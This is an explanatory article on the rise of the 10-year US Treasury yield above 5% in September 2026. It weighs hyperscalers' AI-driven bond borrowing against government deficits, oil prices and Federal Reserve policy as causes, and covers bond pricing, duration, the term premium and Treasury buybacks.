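# AI borrowing and the rise of the 10-year US Treasury yield above 5% in September 2026

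## The 10-year Treasury yield and its rise above 5%

The 10-year Treasury yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding a 10-year US government note until it matures. Lenders use it as a benchmark to set interest rates on mortgages and company loans. In September 2026, the yield rose above 5% for the first time since 2007. Large technology companies were selling record amounts of bonds at the time to pay for AI data centres, and late that month Hindustan Times, an Indian daily, asked whether Big Tech's AI debt was pushing up US yields.

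Hindustan Times' *Why is the US bond market under pressure?* (2026), an explainer of 3 September, had already listed AI borrowing as a possible cause of rising yields, alongside Japanese bond yields, the interest rates of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and $40 trillion of US government debt. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026), from 25 August, has a similar list. It gives most weight to the government's own debt and adds that borrowing costs were also rising for most of the other G7 governments. These other pressures could have raised yields without AI borrowing. The dispute was over whether AI borrowing added to the rise, and by how much.

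### Prices and yields

The US government borrows by selling bills that mature in a year or less, notes that mature in two to ten years, and bonds that mature in 20 or 30 years. Most people call all of them bonds, according to a May 2026 primer on the Croatian news site Advance. A 10-year note pays fixed interest, called the coupon, twice a year, and the government repays the face value after ten years. Holders can sell the note before then at the market price.

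The coupon stays the same whatever happens to interest rates, so all the adjustment falls on the price. Take a note with a face value of 100 and a coupon of 4, paid once a year to keep the sum short. While new notes also yield 4%, it trades at 100. Suppose the market yield then rises to 5.12%, roughly where it stood on 23 September. Nobody will now pay 100 for 4 a year. The price has to fall until the coupons, together with the gain from buying below 100 and getting 100 back at the end, return 5.12% a year to the new buyer:

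price = 4/1.0512 + 4/1.0512² + … + 4/1.0512¹⁰ + 100/1.0512¹⁰

The ten coupons are worth 30.7 today and the final repayment is worth 60.7, for a total of 91.4. (With half-yearly coupons, as on real notes, the total is 91.3.) An owner who paid 100 still receives every payment on time if she keeps the note, but she gives up the higher return she could now earn elsewhere. She takes the loss in cash only if she sells.

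Traders calculate the yield from the price by solving this equation for the interest rate. Price and yield move in opposite directions. On 25 November, for example, the yield fell by 0.056 percentage points while the price of the current 10-year note rose by 14/32 of a point, to 101 7/32, according to Morningstar's *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.845%* (2026).

The yield fell by 5.6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) that day, and the price rose by about 0.43%. At that rate, a change of one percentage point in the yield would move the price by a little under 8%. This sensitivity is called the note's duration, and it is higher for longer fixed-rate bonds. The same change in yield would move the price of a two-year note by less than 2%.

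Duration comes up often in arguments about AI debt, because a long company bond exposes its holder to the same interest-rate risk as a long Treasury. *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026), a newsletter article of 26 September, argues that the scarce thing is investors' willingness to take on more duration at a given price. It rejects the idea that Amazon and the government draw on one fixed pool of savings, since banks create new deposits when they lend.

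The term premium is the extra yield that investors want for holding one long bond instead of a series of short ones. If they expected one-year Treasuries to pay 4.2% on average over the coming decade, and the 10-year note yielded 5%, the term premium would be 0.8 percentage points. Nobody can observe those expectations directly, so economists estimate them with models. Their estimates differ, which is one reason it is hard to settle what caused a rise in yields.

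Inflation-indexed Treasuries make it much easier to see the real yield, which is the yield after expected inflation. The Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026) lists the 10-year yield on 4 August as 4.63% for ordinary Treasuries and 2.40% for inflation-indexed ones, so investors were allowing for inflation of roughly 2.2% a year.

Company bonds pay a spread, the extra yield over a Treasury of similar maturity. If the Treasury yields 5.1% and the company's bond yields 5.9%, the spread is 80 basis points. Spreads widen when demand for the bonds falls. Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in July 2026 and received orders for 2.5 times that amount, down from 3.2 times in March. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had to add 18 to 21 basis points to the yield on its longest bonds to sell them.

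The rival explanations of September's rise work through different parts of the yield. The 10-year yield rises if investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep raising short-term rates. An oil shock can add to expected inflation. A glut of long-term bonds, whoever is selling them, should mainly raise the term premium, and therefore the real yield. Metrobank's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market*, a Reuters analysis from June, reported this pattern, with real yields up and inflation expectations fairly well contained. The pattern fits both an AI investment boom and heavy government borrowing, so it is not enough to distinguish between them.

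### The yield in 2026

Reports from September give different figures for the same day, mostly because some use closing yields and others use intraday yields, taken during trading. The official daily figure is a closing yield. As the US Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026) explains, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York collects indicative bid prices, not actual trades, at about 3:30 p.m. The Treasury fits a curve through them and reads off the yield at exactly ten years. The Federal Reserve republishes the result, and the St. Louis Fed includes the series in its public database, FRED.

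News agencies also quote market closes. Dow Jones uses 3 p.m. figures from Tradeweb, a trading platform. The two kinds of close hardly differ. For 23 November, Morningstar's *10-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 4.919%* (2026) gives 4.919% from Tradeweb, and EconoTimes' *US 10-year Treasury yield falls 0.20 point over the week* (2026) gives 4.92% from the St. Louis data. Intraday highs can be well above both.

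The yield began 2026 at about 4.15%. On 23 February, just before the war with Iran, the official figure was 4.03%, according to YCharts' *10 Year Treasury Rate* (2026), and four days later the Tradeweb close reached its low for the year, 3.961%. US crude then rose from $71 a barrel on 2 March to almost $115 on 7 April, according to Ehsan's *The 10-Year Yield Just Broke Its 2007 Peak* (2026). The yield was 4.57% by 21 May and 4.75% at the end of July.

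In August the Treasury intervened with a multi-billion-dollar programme to buy back some of its bonds. Yields dipped, then resumed rising (Pringle 2026, *As 10-year Treasury yield hits 5%, debt hawks are eyeing a national*). The 10-year yield was probably still 4.7% or 4.8% in early September. Ehsan gives a real yield of 2.43% for 8 September, the same as on 3 August, when the nominal yield was 4.70%. The nominal yield would have been far from that level on 8 September only if expected inflation had changed a good deal in between.

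The yield passed 5% in trading on Monday 14 September. Pringle reported it at 5.027% the next morning, and *US 10-year treasury yield hits highest level since 2007 amid inflation fears* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, put it at 5.04% in early trading the same day. Xinhua cited oil, persistent inflation and the prospect of further rate increases. The Federal Reserve raised rates that week.

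The yield closed above 5% a few days later. 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Breaks 5% for the First Time This Cycle* (2026), which draws on FRED, reported the first such close, at 5.01%, on the evening of 21 September. The official series comes out with a short delay, so the close was probably on Friday 18 September. The previous peak was 4.98%, in October 2023, according to The FRED Blog's *Recent behavior of the 10-year Treasury yield*.

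The yield then kept reaching new highs. Ruberry (2026), in *US 10-year Treasury yield hits 19-year high on strong manufacturing data*, links the 23 September jump to signs of a hot economy and expectations of more rate increases. The next day, dpa-AFX (2026) reported another rise in *Ten-Year Yield Jumps To Highest Closing Level Since July 2007*.

The 10-year yield officially closed at 5.18% on 24 September, up seven basis points, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Hits 5.18%, a New Cycle High* (2026), which cites FRED. Other accounts give 5.12% and 5.22% for that day. The rise of seven basis points implies a close of 5.11% on the 23rd, so the 5.12% fits the previous day better. The 5.22% was an intraday reading. By 28 September the official close was 5.24%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Hits 5.24%, Tightening the Screws on Markets* (2026).

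On 30 September the yield passed its 2007 highs. It reached 5.304% during trading, just above the 2007 intraday peak of 5.303%. Ehsan compares that day's market close, which heHere gives as 5.297%, with the highest official close of 2007, 5.26% on 12 June. Comparing a market close with an official one is slightly loose, but the margin of nearly four basis points is far bigger than the usual gap between the two measures. The most recent higher close Ehsan cites is the official 5.32% on 14 May 2002. The yield on 30 September was therefore the highest since 2002, while "the highest since 2007" is correct for the two weeks before.

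That record came on the same morning as lower-than-expected inflation data. The Federal Reserve's preferred measure of inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was 3.0% for August, while economists had expected 3.3%. Lower inflation normally raises bond prices, but investors sold anyway. The real yield had by then reached 2.93%. Of the 60 basis points that the 10-year yield had gained since 3 August, 50 were in the real yield, and only about 10 could have been compensation for higher expected inflation. The September rise is therefore hard to explain by fear of inflation alone. The other proposed explanations remain possible, including expectations of higher Federal Reserve policy rates, which also raise real yields.

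The rise quickly affected home buyers. The average rate on a 30-year fixed mortgage was 7.3% on 30 September, the highest since November 2023.

The Tradeweb close peaked at 5.310% on 5 October, and the yield was back under 5% by 22 October. It was above 5% again in mid-November and well below it by 25 November. In the first days of December it returned above 5% after a jump of 13 basis points, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026) reported on 3 December.

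| Date (2026) | 10-year yield | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 4.03% | official close | YCharts |
| 27 February | 3.961% (low of the year) | market close | Morningstar |
| 21 May | 4.57% | official close | Advance |
| 31 July | 4.75% | official close | Federal Reserve |
| 4 August | 4.63% | official close | Federal Reserve |
| 15 September | 5.04% | intraday | Xinhua |
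| 18 September (probable date) | 5.01% | official close | 24/7 Wall St. |
| 24 September | 5.18% | official close | 24/7 Wall St. |
| 28 September | 5.24% | official close | 24/7 Wall St. |
| 30 September | 5.304% | intraday high | Ehsan |
| 30 September | 5.297% | market close | Ehsan |
| 5 October | 5.310% (high of the year) | market close | Morningstar |
| 22 October | 4.96% | official close | EconoTimes |
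| End of October | 4.93% | market close | Morningstar |
| 16 November | 5.12% | official close | EconoTimes |
| 25 November | 4.845% | market close | Morningstar |
| Early December | 5.06% | official close | 24/7 Wall St. |

### Why the hyperscalers began to borrow

The borrowers are mostly the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. These are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Until recently, most of them had little need of the bond market. In a Reuters analysis from November 2025, *Jitters over AI spending set to grow as US tech giants flood*, Barbuscia (2025) described an aggressive turn to debt by firms that had typically paid for their investments in cash. In March 2026, Gerut (2026) wrote in *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’ are on a $1 trillion borrowing* that these companies had pivoted to debt after years of "printing cash".

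The hyperscalers borrowed mostly because their capital expenditure (capex) had grown until it took up nearly all of their operating cash flow. Capex is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Operating cash flow is the money a company's business brings in after running costs, and it also pays for dividends, share buybacks and debt repayments. A company that brings in $100 billion and spends $95 billion of it on data centres has $5 billion left for everything else. If it wants to build more the next year, it can run down its savings, issue new shares or borrow.

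The world's richest companies could no longer rely on their cash alone to stay in the AI race, The Straits Times reported on 6 October in *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). Most of the big technology companies could start borrowing easily because they owed so little. Barbuscia noted that their debts were still low for their size, even as investors grew uneasy about the pace of new borrowing. By July 2026, forecasters expected the five largest to issue $175 billion of new bonds that year and $300 billion a year in later years, according to Fortune.

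The change may affect the Treasury market in two ways. Companies usually keep part of their spare cash in short-term government securities, so a hyperscaler that spends its savings stops lending to the government. When it then sells bonds, it may also compete with the government for lenders.

The timing, however, does not suggest that the bond sales raised yields right away. Barbuscia dates the start of the burst of sales to September 2025. In late November 2025, when investors were already nervous about the volume, the 10-year yield was about 4.04%, based on Morningstar's year-on-year comparison. Three months later, just before the war with Iran, it was 4.03%.

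## The view that AI borrowing is pushing Treasury yields up

Bloomberg reported on 17 August 2026 that many investors and analysts saw AI borrowing playing a growing role in the rise in Treasury yields, because it strained the market's ability to absorb so much debt. The article also ran in National Mortgage News as *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026). In a note on 24 August, the economist Ed Yardeni, who runs Yardeni Research, described how this effect would work. *AI hyperscalers issuing a flood of bonds are 'reverse crowding out'* (Ma, 2026) quotes the note at length.

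### Yardeni's argument

Yardeni starts with the volume of company bonds. He put sales of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, at about $1.7 trillion from January to July, 27% ahead of 2025 and on course to pass $2 trillion for the first time. The $1.7 trillion is probably too high. Axios, using data from the securities industry body SIFMA, gives the same growth rate but a total of only $1.36 trillion, and $1.7 trillion in seven months would put the year's total at almost $3 trillion. The growth rate matters more to the argument, but it covers all investment-grade companies, including banks and drug makers, so it is only a rough guide to how much AI companies added.

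Companies that want to sell many more bonds normally have to offer a wider spread over Treasuries to find buyers. Yardeni observed that AI companies hardly had to widen their spreads, because demand for their bonds was so strong.

In his account, some of the money for these purchases would otherwise have gone to the government: "Capital flowing into corporate bonds is capital not flowing into Treasuries." The switch is easiest to imagine with the strongest companies. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer of Siebert Financial, gave the example of Microsoft in The Straits Times in October. Microsoft has a higher credit rating than the US government, so an investor who wants a safe dollar bond may need only a little extra yield to prefer Microsoft's. Yardeni also pointed out that private foreign investors had bought more US corporate bonds than Treasuries over the past year.

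Few investors can switch completely from Treasuries to corporate bonds. Yulia Alekseeva, the head of fixed income at MissionSquare Investments, told Axios that the corporate bond market is not deep enough for that, and that institutions face limits on how much credit risk they can take. But Treasury yields can rise even if only some investors switch, because the yield depends on the price at which the Treasury can sell its last few bonds, and a modest loss of buyers can lower that price.

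With its deficit heading for $2 trillion, the government cannot quickly reduce its borrowing, so it has to offer yields high enough to bring buyers back.

Suppose investors want an extra 70 basis points of yield to hold Amazon's 10-year bond instead of a Treasury, so Amazon's bond yields 5.2% when Treasuries yield 4.5%. Amazon then sells a very large new bond, and investors sell Treasuries to buy it. If this pushes the Treasury yield up to 4.7%, Amazon's bonds have to yield 5.4% to keep the same spread, so both borrowers pay more even though the spread hasn't changed.

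So the market may be under considerable strain even when a narrow spread suggests that it is absorbing AI debt easily. However, spreads would also stay narrow if the Federal Reserve or an oil shock had pushed all yields up together. Yardeni's account of how AI borrowing could raise Treasury yields is coherent and consistent with August prices, but those prices are also consistent with the other explanations.

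Yardeni called the result "a classic crowding-out effect". Economists have mostly used the term for the opposite case, in which government borrowing raises interest rates and displaces private investment. Jurrien Timmer, director of global macro at the fund manager Fidelity Investments, therefore prefers "reverse crowding out". Ma adds that the effect could reinforce itself, because higher yields increase the government's interest bill, already about $1 trillion a year, and the Treasury then has to sell more bonds to pay it.

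### Borrowers who do not mind the price

When interest rates rise, some borrowers usually drop out. A developer who expects a block of flats to earn 7% a year will build it with money borrowed at 5%, but not at 7.5%. A company that expects a data centre to earn 20% will build at either rate. On a $10 billion data centre, the higher rate adds $250 million a year in interest, against an expected income of $2 billion.

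In an interview on 20 August, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called much of AI companies' bond issuance "almost yield-agnostic" (CNBC, 2026). He said the companies expected such high returns from AI that they didn't really care what they paid to borrow.

This matters because borrowers who drop out normally limit the rise in yields. In a simple model:

rise in yields = extra bonds ÷ (extra buying by investors + reduction in borrowing, both per percentage point)

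The same amount of AI debt raises yields more when AI companies and other borrowers don't cut back as yields rise. In an invented example, companies want to sell an extra $300 billion of bonds. For each percentage point that yields rise, investors buy $500 billion more and borrowers sell $250 billion less. Yields then rise by 300/750, or 0.4 percentage points. If no borrower cuts back, they rise by 300/500, or 0.6 points.

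The federal government also keeps borrowing when yields rise, which leaves home buyers and ordinary businesses to do most of the cutting back. Goldman Sachs' trading desk reached a similar conclusion in an August note quoted by Pound Sterling Live (2026). The traders described rates as "increasingly a supply problem", with massive government deficits alongside AI capex that could exceed $1 trillion a year, and they thought real yields would have to be high enough for investors to buy all the resulting debt. They wrote that any spending cuts forced by the market would fall mostly on the private sector, since "governments rarely volunteer austerity". The note describes the government and AI companies as joint causes and doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

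Bessent's remark is an impression, and it probably fits some companies much better than others. Microsoft can pay an extra percentage point of interest out of its profits. The riskier data-centre companies were paying more than 9% by October, according to The Straits Times, so their projects have to earn high returns to cover the interest. *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), a short analysis by the index provider MSCI, predicts that rising costs will dampen future bond sales. Yardeni thought in October that more expensive credit would curb some of the excesses but might not slow capital spending much, because local opposition and shortages of labour and materials had already slowed the building of data centres.

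Bessent was also surprised that AI companies were selling such long bonds. He expects AI to raise productivity and lower inflation, which would bring down interest rates. He suggested that a finance chief who shared that view would borrow for about five years. The companies' choice matters to the Treasury market because each dollar borrowed for 30 years leaves investors with about 3.4 times as much interest-rate risk as a dollar borrowed for five, based on the durations of bonds with a 5.5% coupon.

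### One cause or the main cause

Most of the prominent people who blame AI borrowing present it as one cause among several. On 16 September, the day the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate to a range of 3.75% to 4%, a reporter asked its chair, Kevin Warsh, why the 10-year yield had been rising. Warsh replied that the hyperscalers were raising money, that "the competition for capital is real" and that it "partly explains the increase in yields" (Roytburg, 2026, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*). He also cited a stronger economy and the war with Iran, and said that the list was not exhaustive. He did not mention the federal deficit, which is the explanation most bond investors give, but this is weak evidence of what he thinks about deficits because he believes the Fed should leave fiscal policy to Congress.

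Warsh added AI borrowing to his account late. On 29 July he attributed a sharp rise in yields over the previous six weeks to economic data, and perhaps to the Fed giving fewer hints about future rates, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). He mentioned the surge in AI investment only as a separate development. *In Our Time* (2026), his remarks a month later at the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers, came closer to the idea. He recalled the years when economists worried about a "global saving glut", with too much capital and too few good uses for it, and contrasted them with the capital now pouring into AI. The glut was a standard explanation for low interest rates, so rates should be higher if AI investment has used it up.

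Mohamed El-Erian, chief economic adviser at the insurer Allianz, gave AI borrowing more weight. In "America Is About to Get More Expensive", which The New York Times published on 20 August, he argued that the usual explanations (inflation, government debt and fuel prices) could mislead policymakers. He named four new forces and called the surge in borrowing by technology companies "the most notable", according to extracts in *El-Erian looks at the bond market*, a thread on a Motley Fool forum. The investment firm Gramercy summarises the other three as weaker demand for Treasuries from their usual foreign buyers, sharply higher real yields, and spillovers to the government bonds of US allies.

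Two of the four do little to explain the rise, because higher real yields are part of the rise itself and the spillovers result from it. This leaves AI borrowing and the loss of foreign buyers. El-Erian also pointed to the deficit on 4 September, when he predicted further upward pressure on yields because he saw no appetite in the US for immediate fiscal consolidation, according to Ya Libnan's *Global bond sell-off likely not over yet* (2026), which carried his CNBC interview.

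Bessent holds the mildest version of this view. In the August interview he accepted that AI was causing "a short-term competition for capital", but he was defending larger buybacks of Treasuries at the time, and he also blamed thin summer trading. On 31 August, again speaking to CNBC (2026), he dismissed talk of a "crowding problem" and predicted a productivity boom. A Treasury Secretary has an interest in blaming high yields on company borrowing and a quiet August, because both are temporary and neither is his doing. That is a reason to give his account of why yields rose less weight than his description of how AI companies borrow.

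Most other economists and investors hold views between those of Bessent and El-Erian. *Three Borrowers Walk Into The Bond Market* (Wolfers, 2026) compares the bond market to a market for apples, since loans cost more when more people want them. It lists the AI build-out alongside a federal deficit of about 6% of GDP and the possibility that governments will borrow heavily for their armed forces. Alekseeva said AI bonds were "adding upward pressure" on long-term yields. Chris Della Fave of the fund-raising adviser Post Oak Group made a stronger claim, telling The Straits Times that AI debt would keep yields from falling dramatically even if the war and the oil market settled down.

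The unqualified version of this view is more common in headlines. The investment adviser Blaine Townsend opens his October article for Kiplinger, *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher*, by saying that technology companies are borrowing so heavily that "they're driving up interest rates".

Yardeni attributes less of the rise in yields to AI borrowing than his August note might suggest. In mid-October, he wrote in *US MARKET CALL* (Yardeni, 2026) that the recent rise in bond yields "mostly reflects better-than-expected economic growth". Two days earlier, in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026), he had called this his longstanding view. If so, he can only have meant in August that AI borrowing was a contributing cause, even though he wrote without qualification that it was "causing Treasury yields to rise".

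AI spending is part of that growth, however. Yardeni calls data centre construction a major engine of the US economy. AI could therefore raise yields even if companies paid for their data centres entirely in cash, because the data centres would still add to the demand for workers, chips and electricity, and the Fed might raise rates in response. People who say that "AI is pushing up yields" may mean either this effect or crowding out. Fast growth is not evidence of crowding out.

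### Is there a fixed pool of money to lend?

Roytburg explains Warsh's remark by saying that there is only so much money to lend at any given time, so if Amazon and Oracle borrow hundreds of billions of dollars of it, less remains for the government. Economists call this the loanable-funds version of crowding out. ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS objects that there is no fixed pool of money to lend.

The objection is that AI companies' borrowing does not use up the money available to buy Treasuries. When a bank lends Oracle $1 billion, it credits Oracle's account with $1 billion of new deposits, so nobody has to save the money first. If Oracle sells a bond instead, investors pay for it with deposits they already own. Oracle spends these on builders and chips, and the builders and chip makers could then use them to buy Treasuries. Government borrowing does not use up the money either. If the federal government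 spends $100 billion more than it collects in taxes, the private sector ends up with $100 billion more in financial assets.

Warsh would probably accept much of this. In a footnote to his Jackson Hole speech, he quotes Ravi Menon, the former head of Singapore's central bank, as saying that commercial banks create money. Borrowers can compete for capital even if the stock of it isn't fixed.

The objection is sound against the simple version of the argument, but two things remain scarce. The first is real resources. Banks cannot create electricians or power stations, so if the economy is already at full capacity, a borrower with new deposits mostly bids up prices. That is the growth and inflation effect again, and it would reach Treasury yields largely through the Fed. Yardeni's argument still holds because the second, investors' willingness to hold long-term interest-rate risk, is also limited.

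After Oracle sells its bond, the private sector as a whole has the same deposits as before and an extra $1 billion of long bonds. Deposits keep their face value when interest rates rise, but a one-percentage-point rise in yields would reduce the market value of Oracle's bond by about 13%, or $130 million, if it matured in 30 years and paid 5.5%. Investors have to bear that added risk. Pension funds and life insurers want some long bonds because they have payments to make decades from now, but beyond a certain amount investors want a higher return for taking on more.

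The higher return investors demand for bearing interest-rate risk is the term premium, and the Treasury has to pay it too. A 30-year Treasury carries much the same interest-rate risk as a 30-year Oracle bond, so investors who can earn more for bearing that risk in one market will not accept less in the other. Many investors cannot move freely between the two markets, but MSCI still expects some upward pressure on Treasury yields whenever companies sell a lot of debt.

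AI companies also add more interest-rate risk to the market than many other borrowers do. Banks, for example, often sell fixed-rate bonds and then sign swaps, contracts under which they receive fixed payments and make floating ones. The buyers of the bonds take on interest-rate risk, but the bank takes the same amount off the market through the swap, so its borrowing adds none on balance. AI companies keep the fixed rates on their bonds and use swaps to fix the rates on their private loans, which usually float. Both therefore add to the risk that other investors must hold. MSCI draws this account from research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.

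Wider spreads weaken the duration version of the argument less than Yardeni's August version, which works best when investors regard AI bonds as close substitutes for Treasuries. El-Erian was already describing company spreads as widening that month, and MSCI warned on 3 September that hyperscalers' bonds compete less directly with Treasuries as their spreads rise towards normal levels. The duration version is less affected because a spread is largely payment for the risk of default and the difficulty of selling the bond, so an Oracle bond whose spread has doubled still has nearly the same duration as before.

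The defensible claim is that AI companies have given investors more long-term interest-rate risk to hold, and that the government pays more interest as a result. This doesn't require a shortage of savings, and it makes AI borrowing one cause of higher yields, though the size of its effect is unknown. ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS accepts the mechanism but concludes, from figures in the Financial Times' Alphaville blog, that the effect is far too small to explain most of the rise.

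Real yields rose over the summer, which is consistent with this claim but equally consistent with heavy government borrowing being the cause. In July the 30-year inflation-indexed yield reached 2.97%, its highest since the Treasury reintroduced the security in 2010. Axios' *The great rate reset* (2026) concluded that investors wanted a higher return for lending over long periods.

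## The view that government debt is the main cause

Many bond investors blame the government's borrowing, which, like AI companies' borrowing, adds long-term bonds to the market. In the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, the US government spent $1.99 trillion more than it collected, according to Treasury figures in Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The only two larger deficits on record came during the pandemic.

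Governments usually run their biggest deficits in recessions, when tax receipts fall and benefit payments rise. The US economy was growing, but *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (Lawder, 2026) put the deficit at about 6.2% of GDP. The average over the past 50 years is 3.8%, according to February projections by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's non-partisan forecaster, as summarised by the House Budget Committee (2026). PBS asked what would happen in the next severe recession if the government already had to pay this much to borrow in good times. Anyone who lends to the government for 30 years has to expect several recessions in that time.

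Gross federal debt passed $40 trillion in August, up from $38.6 trillion in February. The total includes money the government owes to its own accounts, such as the Social Security trust funds. The Treasury market is smaller, at about $32 trillion according to Fortune, but it matters more for yields because investors must be willing to hold all of it.

Some of the most dependable buyers of Treasuries have pulled back. According to *U.S. debt is even worse than it seems* (Ma, 2026), foreign central banks now play a smaller role in the Treasury market and have bought gold instead. The manager of Norway's $2.3 trillion sovereign wealth fund has proposed moving some of its bond holdings out of Treasuries. Hedge funds have become major buyers, but they care more about price, so the Treasury has to offer them an attractive yield.

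### Brooks's evidence of weak demand

Robin Brooks, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, looked for signs of weak demand for Treasuries. In *US Debt is in Worse Shape than you Think* (Brooks, 2026), published on 1 September, he argued that disappointing economic news no longer lowered yields. Such news normally lowers them because investors expect slower growth, less inflation and lower interest rates from the Federal Reserve.

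Brooks compared each major data release with what forecasters had expected, giving more weight to releases that help predict GDP growth. The average surprise over the previous 60 trading days was about half a standard deviation below expectations. July's job and retail sales figures were weak, and an August survey of Chicago businesses was weaker still. Yet the 10-year yield had risen. Brooks also measured the correlation between data surprises and daily changes in the yield over 30-day periods. It is usually around 0.3, but by the end of August it was slightly below zero. His "obvious explanation" was that investors were more worried about the path of the deficit and were pushing up long-term yields whatever the data showed.

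The correlation is weak evidence. Brooks calls it noisy, and if the true correlation were still 0.3, a 30-day sample would give a negative figure by chance about one time in 20. The 10-year yield was also about 4.70% on both 3 and 20 August, so the main thing to explain is why it didn't fall.

Oil could be part of the answer. An oil shock both weakens growth and raises inflation, so yields can stay high despite poor retail sales without any loss of faith in the government. Brooks's index would largely miss this because it weights the data by what they imply for growth. Ma pointed out that the war with Iran had intensified and that oil prices were rising again. But the timing fits the end of Brooks's period better than the beginning. Brent crude, the international benchmark, was above $100 a barrel in late July and a little above $91 in mid-August, and it did not pass $100 again until 9 September.

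Inflation-indexed Treasuries also give some support to the oil explanation. The 10-year real yield was no higher on 8 September than on 3 August, while the ordinary yield rose by about 10 basis points, so the whole increase was compensation for inflation. If investors had simply wanted a higher return for holding government debt, the real yield should have risen. Brooks could reply that weak data should have pulled the real yield down, so even a flat one is a bad sign.

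Expectations of higher Fed rates are a bigger problem for his argument. The two-year yield depends mostly on what investors expect the Fed to do over the next two years, while doubts about the government's long-term finances should hit 30-year bonds hardest. Wealth Professional's *Bond market erases Treasury's buyback rally in under 24 hours* gives yields for 20 August, and Mortgage Professional America's *Market delivers a swift rebuke* (2026) gives them for 9 September:

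| Maturity | 20 August | 9 September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.185% | 4.415% | +23 basis points |
| 10 years | 4.704% | 4.841% | +14 basis points |
| 30 years | 5.248% | 5.292% | +4 basis points |

Short-term yields rose most, as one would expect if investors were preparing for the Fed to raise rates. This comparison isn't quite fair to Brooks, because it runs past the date of his post and includes a strong jobs report on 4 September. The Treasury had also just promised to buy more long-term bonds, which may have held the 30-year yield down. However, Chinn (2026) reported in *Yields Up (Again), Yield Curve Steepening* that the gap between long-term and short-term yields was widening by 28 September. That fits Brooks's account better than the August data do.

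In its November *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury*, the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee, a group of dealers and investors, attributed the rise since early August to a stronger economy "and associated financing needs", disrupted energy supplies, and the Fed's rate increase and projections. "Financing needs" could include companies' borrowing as well as the government's.

Even if Brooks is right that demand for Treasuries was weak, the deficit may not be the reason. Investors who had just bought a large amount of Amazon or Oracle debt would also want fewer Treasuries, and yields would then stay high despite poor economic data. His test therefore cannot show whether the deficit or corporate borrowing weakened demand.

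### The Treasury's buybacks

The 30-year yield reached 5.34% on 18 August, its highest since 2007. The next day, the Treasury announced that it would buy back more of its long-term bonds, raising the maximum from $2 billion to at least $4 billion per operation for bonds with 10 to 30 years left to run (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Announces Increased Sizes of Nominal Long-End Liquidity Support Buybacks*, 2026). The larger purchases would start on 9 September and continue until 4 November.

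In a buyback, the Treasury buys old bonds from investors before they mature. Unlike the Fed, it can't create money to pay for them, so it has to use its cash, which stood at about $940 billion, or sell new short-term debt, according to Reuters' *US Treasury to stick to debt auction schedule despite bigger buybacks* (2026). Investors then hold fewer long-term bonds and therefore less interest-rate risk, which should lower long-term yields a little. But the government must still finance the same deficit, and if it pays for the buyback with short-term debt, it has to refinance sooner at whatever rate then applies.

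The official aim of the larger buybacks was to make older bonds easier to trade. *US Treasury to double sizes of some debt buyback operations* (Psaledakis, Lawder and Burns, 2026) reports that the Treasury cited the large volume of bonds that investors regularly offered to sell it, and that on 18 August they had offered nearly $20 billion in a $2 billion operation. FXStreet (2026) replied that these investors were trying to get rid of Treasuries, and that the offers that day were the smallest of the year for bonds of that maturity. It also noted that the Treasury had said in its guidance that it did not currently intend to use buybacks to relieve acute market stress.

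The sums were small. Connect CRE, a property news site, calculated that doubling the size of the seven remaining buyback operations added about $14 billion over the quarter. The Treasury typically sells $69 billion of two-year notes in a single auction. Even an extra $120 billion of buybacks a year would equal only 0.4% of marketable debt, according to CME Group, which runs futures exchanges. By comparison, the Fed's bond-buying programme added $4.9 trillion to its balance sheet between March 2020 and March 2022.

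The buybacks are larger relative to the supply of very long bonds. The Treasury planned to auction $111 billion of 20- and 30-year bonds from August to October, based on the schedule in U.S. Treasury's *Quarterly Refunding Statement of Deputy Assistant Secretary for Federal Finance Brian Smith* (2026). If it bought $6 billion, the limit it chose in September, in each of the seven operations, it would take an extra $28 billion of long bonds off the market, or about a quarter of the new supply. Some effect on 30-year yields is therefore plausible.

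Any effect of the buybacks on yields soon became hard to see. The 30-year yield fell as low as 5.187% on the day of the announcement, but was back at 5.248% a day later. On 9 September, the Treasury capped its next purchase at $6 billion, and yields rose again. *US Treasury yields surge as $6 billion bond buyback disappoints markets* (Katanich, 2026) reports that some traders had hoped for $10 billion or more. *US Treasury yields near 25-year highs* (Rao, 2026) reports that the 30-year yield briefly reached its highest level since 2002 at the end of the month.

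Besides the buybacks, Bessent suggested that AI companies sell shorter-term bonds, and he joined Japan in buying yen over the summer. Japan can sell Treasuries to raise dollars to support the yen, and the joint operation appeared to be partly an attempt to avoid such sales, according to *What the Treasury's Buyback Surprise Says About the Bond Market* (Patterson, 2026).

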